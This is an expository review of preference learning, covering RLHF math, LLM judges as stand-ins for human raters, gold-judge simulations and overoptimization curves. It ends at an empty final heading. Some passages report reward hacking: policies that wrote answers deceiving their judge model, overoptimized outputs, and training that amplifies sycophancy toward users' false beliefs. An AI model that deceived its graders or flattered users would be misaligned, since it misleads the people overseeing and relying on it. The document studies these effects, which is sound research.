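# Using an LLM judge as a stand-in for human feedback in preference-learning experiments

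## How models learn from preferences and where a judge replaces the person

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect pairs of its answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people pick. OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, among others, have used it since. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats it as one of several training stages, the one that mostly shapes style and the small qualities of an answer that are hard to write down as rules.

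Asking people for their preferences is expensive, and a developer can see which answer a person chose but has to guess why. Researchers have responded to both difficulties by replacing the person with a second language model, called a judge. The judge receives the same prompt and answers and returns a choice or a score. How much an experiment with a judge can reveal about learning from people depends partly on where in the training process the judge is used.

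### From a choice to a trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates two answers, a rater picks the better one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several chatbots. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The user preferred the longer answer, but the label records only that preference. The user may have chosen it for the correct name, the full sentence or the advice about sources. We would need labels on many other pairs to begin to separate these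 explanations.

Raters compare answers because comparing is easier than scoring, which is easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought the method to modern neural networks.

Training uses far more text than people label. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained each policy on 2 million sampled answers but had between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons to guide it. A reward model makes this possible by scoring any answer the policy might produce, including answers that no person has seen. It is usually a language model whose word-predicting last layer the developers have replaced with a layer that outputs a single number.

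The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so there is a 73% chance that the rater picks the first answer. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win and the zero point is arbitrary. This limits what can be learned about a rater's criteria from their choices, which show how much better one answer is than another on the same prompt but not how good either one is.

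Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the second, so an unexpected choice moves the scores more. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

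In the last step the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would pull the policy far from the model it started as. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and for a single answer y to a prompt x the quantity to maximize becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / ρ(y given x) )

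Here π is the policy, ρ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to produce a certain answer, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.9. The average of that logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence between the two models. Researchers call it the KL distance, although Lambert points out that it is not a true distance mathematically.

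A small β can turn a mild preference among raters into a near certainty in the model. Lambert derives the policy that would maximize this objective exactly. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the answers that scored 1.2 and 0.2. With β at 1, the best policy is 2.7 times as likely to give the first answer as the second, which is the same 73-to-27 split that the raters' own choices would show. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

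The penalty also keeps the policy producing outputs that the reward model can score reliably. Christiano and colleagues saw the effect of unreliable scores when they collected labels only at the start of training. Their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. They addressed this by gathering new labels throughout training. In language models, a related failure is called overoptimization, where past a certain point the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels, but they still start from pairs of answers and a choice between them.

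### How a judge gives a verdict

A judge can replace the human rater, by producing preference labels, or the reward model, by scoring the policy's answers as the policy generates them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tried both in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Their labeling prompt began with a description of the task, in some versions as detailed as the instructions that human raters receive. It could also include a few worked examples. The prompt then gave the text and two candidate answers, and ended with a line such as "Preferred Response=" for the judge to complete.

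Other prompts include more of the standard the judge should apply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares chatbots using a prompt that tells the judge to be impartial and to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The judge is also told not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers or the names of the assistants, and to give a short explanation before a verdict of A, B or tie. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, the prompt contains a written principle and the judge picks the answer that fits it better. More recent training often uses a rubric, a checklist written for the particular prompt being answered.

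A judge can compare two answers or grade one answer at a time. Comparing every pair of models means 45 pairings for 10 models and 4,950 for 100. Grading avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two good answers, and that a judge's grades are likely to shift more than its comparisons do from one version of the judge model to the next.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the verdict. Zheng and colleagues drew two similar answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and had judges compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1 in 24%. In three cases out of four, Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first. These models are long out of date, and the test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Still, when a judge has this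 bias, its labels partly reflect the order of the answers rather than the answers themselves.

The usual defense is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times and called everything else a tie. Lee and colleagues instead averaged the judge's preferences across the two orders. For each order, they took the probabilities the judge assigned to the next word being "1" or "2", rather than a written verdict, and rescaled them to sum to one. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is a soft label of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, where the stricter rule would record a tie. The reward model trains on these fractions and so learns that the pair was close. When Lee and colleagues wanted the judge to reason first, they had it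 write an explanation, added that text to the prompt, and then read the probabilities.

In direct scoring, the judge rates a single answer from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues again used the judge's probabilities instead of only the most likely grade. A judge that puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8 gives a weighted score of 7.1, which becomes a reward of about 0.36 when rescaled linearly to the range from −1 to 1. Direct scoring avoids using a reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from the ones it trained on, but it also optimizes the policy directly against the judge's scores, including its quirks. The training judge is whichever model supplies the scores during optimization, whether a prompted judge or a reward model.

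### Labeler, evaluator, stand-in

The same judge with the same prompt can serve quite different purposes, and what counts as a good judge changes with the purpose.

Developers use judges as cheap labelers. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent. Developers want a good product, so a judge whose taste differs from the public's may do no harm and could even help. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while a judge's labels have low noise and high bias. Human raters' random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a judge repeats its mistakes, and the policy learns them.

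Judges also evaluate models after training. Zheng and colleagues designed MT-Bench for this purpose, with 80 multi-turn questions and GPT-4 grading the answers. A judge's errors at this stage can misrank a model but, unlike errors during training, do not change the model itself.

In an experiment, the judge stands in for people, and the researcher wants to learn about feedback itself, such as how many labels a method needs or what a policy learns from them besides what was intended. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that replaces human raters with prompted models, state that their goal is "not to train a good model with simulated data" but to compare training methods. For this purpose, a judge whose preferences were better than people's would be a defect if it led the experiment to a different conclusion. The researcher also needs to know whether a result obtained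 with the judge holds for people. That question hardly arises when a judge only supplies labels for training a model, because developers can test the model on users.

A stand-in for human raters can be a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing verdicts. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used one in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* to test whether a system can learn from fewer labels if it chooses carefully which pairs to ask about. In each round, their system received 32 prompts, generated 100 candidate answers to each with Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and selected two per prompt for comparison. They fitted the reward model to human preference data and built it on the much larger Gemini Pro, so that the simulated raters would be more complicated than anything the learning system could represent. The reward model scored both answers, converted the scores to a probability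 with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the choice at random with that probability. Careful selection saved a great many labels. But the simulator also graded the final result, which makes it a gold judge, meaning that its verdicts count as the truth. Its simulated raters also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Real raters may not, so the saving with them may differ.

### From scripted raters to language-model judges

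Researchers used simulated raters before language-model judges existed. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in which the study's own statistical model generated the "synthetic" human feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran their own experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, where the software keeps a true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one. In parallel runs, a scripted "synthetic oracle" replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true score.

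On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. On most of the games, people did about as well as the oracle or slightly worse. They did clearly better on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because they had been instructed to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, which also helped. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level on human labels, possibly because the short clips confused the raters. The human results come from single runs, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The departures from the oracle in both directions are more informative, because adding random error to the oracle's labels would not explain why human labels sometimes worked better than the true score.

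Ziegler and colleagues brought the idea to language in 2019, training a policy to continue short passages from books in a positive tone. To study the method "in a controlled setting", they first used a mock labeler, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell praise from complaint. It always picked the continuation it rated most positive. Because the true reward was known, they could measure how close training came to the best achievable result. They found that 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices did nearly as well as direct access to the classifier's score. Human raters, however, preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to one optimized for the classifier, by 77% to 23%. The mock labeler was useful for estimating roughly how many labels it takes to recover a known reward, but it was a poor guide to what readers would call positive. It was also far more consistent than people are.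 When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four continuations themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

Later scripts were deliberately imperfect. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark of robot tasks, introduced simulated teachers with a range of irrational habits, and training methods that had done fairly well with a perfectly rational teacher did poorly with these. *RIME* (2024) defines several scripted teachers precisely. The oracle picks the clip with the larger total reward. The "equal" teacher declares a tie when the two totals differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length. The "mistake" teacher flips the correct label with a fixed probability, however obvious the right choice is, whereas a Bradley-Terry rater errs mostly on close calls. These imperfect teachers are guesses about how people go wrong. *Preference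 Transformer* (2023) compared scripted teachers with real ones and found that existing methods performed better with the script on some easy tasks. It concluded that evaluation on scripted teachers "can generate misleading information".

All these scripts need a task with a numerical score, or at least a classifier for the one quality of interest. No such score exists for a helpful reply to a worried employee or a fair summary of a quarrel. A prompted language model can compare two answers to nearly any request, and from 2023 on such models replaced scripts in much of the research on language models. Researchers know less about how these judges decide, because a script contains its complete rule, while a judge's prompt contains only the instructions. Other things also influence the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and researchers find them only by testing for them.

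## The argument for studying feedback through a judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far developers can optimize a policy against a reward model before its answers get worse. This takes so many comparisons that human labels would have cost too much, so the paper uses a fixed reward model that "plays the role of humans" to label the pairs. In the paper's diagram, the real and simulated setups differ only in the labeler.

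Later experiments with judges rest on much the same reasoning, which comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. With people, the standard behind the choices is hidden and every query is costly.
2. A fixed judge can assess any output, as often as the researcher likes, and the researcher can alter it at will.
3. What a model learns depends on the labels, not on who gave them.
4. The judge's labels share the properties of human labels that matter to the question.

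Therefore, what the experiment finds with the judge also holds for people.

The first three premises hold up fairly well, but they would be just as true of a judge whose preferences were the opposite of people's, so only the fourth connects the experiment to people.

### What an experiment with a judge can conclude

Some conclusions need that connection much less than others, and the most modest of these concern a learning method. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges that reason before scoring train better policies than judges that score at once. Smaller judges of both kinds learned from scores given by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which then also graded the policies they trained. Because this single gold judge set the standard throughout, a difference between two policies could not come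 from different standards for a good answer. The comparison requires gpt-oss-120b to score consistently, but not to score as people would.

A stronger conclusion is about the judge itself. In the same experiment, some policies earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b by writing answers that deceived it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, so the finding partly extends to other judges, but people might recognize the deception immediately.

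The strongest conclusions drawn from experiments with LLM judges are about people. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes such a claim in both its title and its abstract. The abstract reports text that raises judges' scores, including the scores of judges absent from training, and concludes that human preferences "can be reverse engineered effectively". Judges' scores are evidence about people because developers train such judges to predict human preferences. But a policy in training soon produces answers unlike the ones on which anyone checked those predictions, so the evidence is weakest where the policy has been optimized most.

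Social scientists face the same choice when they use language models in place of survey respondents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who show that a model matches people in one setting and then treat the two as interchangeable in a related one. Others use the model only to decide which hypotheses and designs are worth testing on people. The second practice requires far less accuracy from the model, because a wrong answer wastes a study but is not reported as a finding.

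### How hidden is a person's standard?

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons with their gold model. Collecting the same number from people would cost $100,000 at a dollar per label, the low end of Lambert's estimate for 2026. Having people grade the trained policies would add to that cost.

The claim that people's standard is hidden can be true only if they have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that often they do not. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One rater in the PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, then 50, then 100.

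If a person picks A over B in 75% of contexts, this could be read as a weak preference for A, which a model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading where the person is weighing real considerations differently each time. They reject it where no preference exists, or where the choices follow the wording or order of the options. They grant that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably rest on stable preferences. The assumption that choices reflect a hidden standard therefore suits some tasks better than others. On a contested political question, a method may recover a judge's criteria perfectly but find no comparable criteria in people.

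Choices reveal only part of a rater's standard, even if that standard is perfectly stable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 5 points to a rater's scores for every answer to one prompt changes no choice. It doesn't change the best policy either, because it multiplies the weight of each answer to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before comparing the models.

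Perfectly consistent choices reveal less about a rater's scores than noisy ones. A rater who always picks the higher-scoring answer makes the same choices whether three answers score 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. A Bradley-Terry rater sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, but less often when the gap is larger, choosing the top answer over the middle one 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads with equal probability to a prize or to a loss of 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, but a consistent rater's rankings don't show whether it does, because winning ranks above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing whatever the size of the prize. Choices between gambles would help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation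 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that they determine a rational chooser's scores except for an added constant and the unit of measurement.

In Gao and colleagues' simulated feedback, the gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They had tried drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the scores, but the results were noisier. The labels they used didn't show how confident the gold model was, so they had to readjust the learned reward models afterward with labels that did.

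Errors are a harder problem than constants and units. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior with the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior. They prove that any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is chosen to match. A rater who always picks the more flattering answer may enjoy flattery and choose well, hate flattery and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and pick out of habit.

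More observation cannot separate a person's wants from their errors, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. If a sensible account of someone's wants and biases is reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it, the reversed account predicts the same behavior and is hardly any longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer than some absurd ones, because human biases take so much detail to describe. Separating wants from errors therefore requires what they call normative assumptions, which cannot be derived from behavior. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that choices that go against a person's scores are random errors, which become less likely as the gap between the scores widens. A rater who regularly mistakes confidence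 for accuracy violates that assumption, and the reward model is then trained to fit the mistake as a preference for confidence.

A gold judge's verdicts are correct by definition, so there are no errors to separate from its preferences, and a researcher can check exactly how much of its standard a method has recovered. But separating errors from preferences is one of the main difficulties of learning from people, and a method that recovers a gold judge's standard has not shown that it can separate the two in human feedback.

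### How fixed is a judge?

A reward model used as a gold judge gives every answer one number, so its choices cannot contradict one another, but a prompted judge's choices can. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines two kinds of contradiction. A judge may score one answer higher but choose the other in a direct comparison, or it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares several ways to get the dollar value a model places on the difference between two offers, including asking about the pair directly, adding up a chain of intermediate steps, and valuing each item separately and subtracting. The paper concludes that the results depend on how the questions are asked and which model answers them, and that a model could pass all the consistency checks and still assign values that a person would not.

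An LLM judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave the same judge identical comparisons across 29 tasks, and it uses the rate at which verdicts flip to recommend how many trials to run. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds less reason for concern, because the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency are often close calls, which matter least for ranking. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know which of two chatbots is better, but less so for someone trying to work out the judge's criteria, because close calls probably reveal its minor criteria.

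Researchers can avoid much of this problem by defining the judge as a complete procedure that specifies the model version, prompt, order of answers and rule for averaging repeated verdicts. The procedure then has a definite output for every pair of answers, although its outputs may not reflect a single coherent standard.

Being able to alter the judge is a bigger advantage than being able to query it cheaply. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models to write lists of invented words or of numbers, with a judge scoring each list. In one version, the judge's only special feature was a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, such as elephants. A second run began from the same weights and prompts, but its judge loved a different animal. Any systematic difference between the trained models therefore came from the judge's favorite animal.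 Nobody could run this experiment with human raters, because it would require changing a person's favorite animal while holding everything else about them constant.

Changing a judge's prompt may not affect its verdicts in the way the researcher intended, however. Kim and Choi found that judges prompted to love different animals differed in whether they favored larger or smaller numbers. Changing "love" to "hate" in the prompt left those preferences mostly unchanged, so the animal's name apparently mattered more than the attitude toward it. Rewriting a judge's instructions is easy, but the researcher has to measure how the new instructions changed the verdicts.

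### Does it matter who gave the labels?

The third premise is almost trivially true of the training algorithm, which receives pairs and choices with no record of who chose. If a person and a judge gave the same label on every pair, the resulting policies would be the same apart from chance. But agreement on every pair is a demanding condition. In methods that collect labels throughout training, the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers, so agreement on a sample drawn at the start does not guarantee agreement later.

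Labels can also contain more than an opinion about quality. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, write five continuations for each sequence of numbers. Using a second copy as the judge, they computed how much more probable each continuation became when the judge's system prompt described it as loving, for instance, cats. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Training on these labels made the first copy more inclined to name cats as its favorite animal, and training on swapped labels made it less inclined to do so. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. The main experiments relied on the judge's internal probabilities, and the results for judges that write out a verdict are only preliminary.

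Kim and Choi found the same kind of transfer with ordinary reinforcement learning on a judge's scores. They tested 48 combinations of model, animal pair, list type and method of giving the judge its preference, and established transfer in 17. The shifts were small, and a mid-sized one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. The preferred animal also influenced the scores of judges from a different model family, but those judges favored different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them.

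These experiments support the premise taken literally, because the scores alone produced the effect. They undermine a looser version of it, in which any two raters with the same view of quality are interchangeable. A judge closely related to the policy can leave patterns in its labels that affect that policy in particular. A person who loves elephants presumably does not sort random numbers the way a judge with the same preference does. Researchers who want a judge to stand in for people therefore have a reason to choose one from a different model family than the policy.

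### Which properties have to match

Researchers sometimes name the property of human feedback that they want the stand-in to share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that they usually make the gold model much larger than the learner, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, to imitate the complexity of human preferences. This is a sensible choice for studying how a learner copes with that complexity. But when researchers study whether training on preferences makes models flatter their users, it matters whether the gold model's labels favor or penalize flattery, not how large the model is.

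Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make this precise. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g be any measure of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the policy that exactly maximizes the score minus the KL penalty, they prove that

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

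where r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and the covariance and the average on the right are taken over the starting model's answers. With a strong penalty, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. Agreement then rises if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones, and falls if they have a lower one. It hardly moves if the starting model almost always corrects the user, since there is little agreement to amplify.

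The reward can be related back to the labels through pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and labels are unlimited, the average log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer in these pairs equals the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. The sign of this average therefore determines whether weak optimization will push toward agreeing with the user or correcting them.

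Raters can prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons even when training makes the model agree less often. Suppose raters choose four-fifths of the agreeing answers over any correction 70% of the time, but choose the remaining fifth, which are dangerous, only once in a thousand times. Agreeing answers then win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.7, because raters reject the dangerous answers much more strongly than they prefer the others. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time, training with β at 10 lowers this slightly, to 49%. Training with β at 1 raises it to 65%, because this stronger optimization concentrates on the highest-scoring answers and the dangerous ones have little effect. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that a large majority does not determine whether training increases or decreases agreement, and that stronger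 optimization can reverse the direction.

The researchers also tested the prediction on public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward. They then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Some of the measured reward gap may come from style, because the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different system prompts. The theorems also assume exact optimization, which real training only approximates.

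Given this result, anyone choosing a stand-in needs to check that the judge leans the same way as people on the behavior under study, over the answers the starting model actually gives. A high overall agreement rate does not guarantee this.

### An example with two features

Suppose answers differ only in quality and flattery, two independent features that each follow a standard normal distribution in the starting model's output. People score an answer as its quality minus half its flattery, while the judge scores it as its quality plus half its flattery. Given two answers, people and the judge always pick the one they score higher.

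The two scores have a correlation of 0.6. If they are normally distributed, both raters order a random pair the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π, or about 70%. This is realistic, since in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) the combined verdict of three models matched human raters on 74 of 100 pairs. The models' and humans' verdicts gave the stronger model win rates of 66% and 63%.

Suppose we now optimize the policy for the judge's score with β = 1. If the features are normally distributed, the best policy raises each feature's average by the judge's weight on it divided by β, so quality rises by 1 and flattery by 0.5. The judge's score rises by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and people's score rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. People are happier with the new policy overall, even though it flatters them more and they dislike flattery. Training on people's own scores would have lowered flattery by 0.5 and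 raised their score by 1.25.

A different judge can have the same agreement rate and lead to the opposite finding. Suppose it weighs quality and flattery exactly as people do but also gives a weight of 1.5 to bulleted lists, an independent feature to which people give no weight.

| Policy optimized for | Agreement with people | Change in the score optimized | Change in people's score | Change in flattery |
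|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's own score | 100% | +1.25 | +1.25 | −0.5 |
| Judge that likes flattery | 70% | +1.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Judge that likes lists | 70% | +3.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

Each change in flattery equals the covariance between flattery and the score being optimized, as Shapira and colleagues' result predicts. All three runs support the conclusion that the method raises whatever score it is given. The second run also shows that its judge rewards flattery. But a researcher who concluded from this that training on people's preferences makes models more flattering would be wrong, and the agreement rate would not reveal the error.

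The example is too simple to produce overoptimization. Halving β doubles every change in the table, and people's score keeps rising however far the policy is optimized. In experiments with gold models, the true score often starts to fall as optimization continues. The example also shows that results can mislead without a large disagreement between the judge and people. If the judge gave flattery a weight of only 0.1, it would agree with people on about 82% of pairs, and flattery would still rise.

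### Accuracy is not enough

Researchers studying simulated survey respondents reached the same conclusion. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of whether political affiliation affects how much people donate, with a language model supplying the donations. If the model guesses slightly too high for one party and slightly too low for the other, its errors can average zero while the estimated difference between the parties is wrong. They cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that treated these labels as human gave an estimate off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in economics, proves that limiting the size of a model's errors is not enough to make it a valid replacement for the original measurement. The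 errors must also leave the estimate of interest unchanged. In an experiment on flattery, a judge whose mistakes depend on flattery fails that condition.

So far, the evidence on how often findings carry over to people comes mostly from models that play participants in psychology experiments rather than judges of answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models consistently reproduced the direction of the main effects but not their size. Hullman and colleagues describe a much larger comparison by Cui and colleagues, which covered 156 published studies. Depending on the model, up to 81% of the main effects reappeared with the same direction and statistical significance, but up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people became significant with the models. If judges behave similarly, an effect that people show will usually appear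 with a judge too, but an effect seen with a judge is much weaker evidence that people show it. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of labels a method needs, would be even less reliable.

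## Simulations that define a judge's verdict as the truth

In the two-feature example, we could calculate exactly how much a bad judge hurt people because we had made up their score. Gold-judge simulations give similar certainty with real language models. A gold judge, whose verdicts count as the truth, labels pairs of answers, and a weaker training judge learns from these labels to predict the gold judge's verdicts. Researchers then optimize a policy against the training judge and have the gold judge score the result.

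The training judge replaces the reward model that a developer would fit to people's choices. It has to be an imperfect copy of the judge that defines the truth, because otherwise there would be no gap between their scores to study. A developer working with human raters can see the reward model's score rise during training, but has to pay for new labels to find out whether the answers are improving. In the simulation, the researcher can compute both judges' scores for every answer at every step.

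### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues set the pattern that later studies follow. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The training judges had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The study used 90,000 of the gold judge's 100,000 comparisons for training and the rest for testing.

They optimized the policy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the training judge picks the one it scores highest. The KL distance between the starting policy and best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

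With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the training judge's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL distance, and R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, these formulas fit the results well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the training judge.

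The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL distance of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 10 gives a gain of 0.83, while picking the best of 60,000 gives 0.66, because increasing n beyond about 147 makes the chosen answers worse. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), although Gao and colleagues warn that their formula for this curve probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

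They found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the training judge cannot explain why the gold score falls. If the training judge's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing high-scoring answers selects partly for quality and partly for noise. When the gold scores and the noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, and the gold score keeps rising with further optimization. The two-feature example never showed a decline for much the same reason, since everything in it was normally distributed. For the gold score to fall, the judge's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the judge learned from. Gao and colleagues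 give the example of a judge that learns to reward length because longer answers were always better in its training data. The policy then lengthens its answers past the point where this helps.

Larger training judges had smaller values of β, and β changed smoothly enough with judge size to predict the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL distance, although the study compared only two sizes. The KL penalty raised the training judge's score at a given distance but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

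They also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If a developer covers the same total distance in k rounds, fitting a new training judge before each round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of β · d · log k. They did not test the assumption behind this prediction, that α and β stay the same from round to round.

### What the design leaves out

A policy that learns from people can go wrong because the reward model misrepresents their labels, or because the labels don't reflect what people want, for instance when raters choose an answer that only looks right. The simulation measures only the first problem, since it defines the gold judge's labels as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

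They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models may be strongly correlated with one another. Their gold judge and training judges all used the GPT-3 architecture. If related models make the same mistakes, a training judge will agree with the gold judge more than it would with people, and the simulation will understate overoptimization.

In one of the paper's examples, a gold judge's mistake becomes part of the simulation's truth. The prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small training judge scored a sponge highest. Among 100, its top choice was about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold judge at −0.34. This is ordinary overoptimization, and the simulation detects it. Among 30,000, its top choice described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in. The gold judge scored this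 answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48. Most people would say the sponge is the right answer, but the simulation treats the pothole as better because the gold judge scored it higher. Scores on single questions are erratic, so this riddle is only weak evidence about the averages.

### Later uses of the setup

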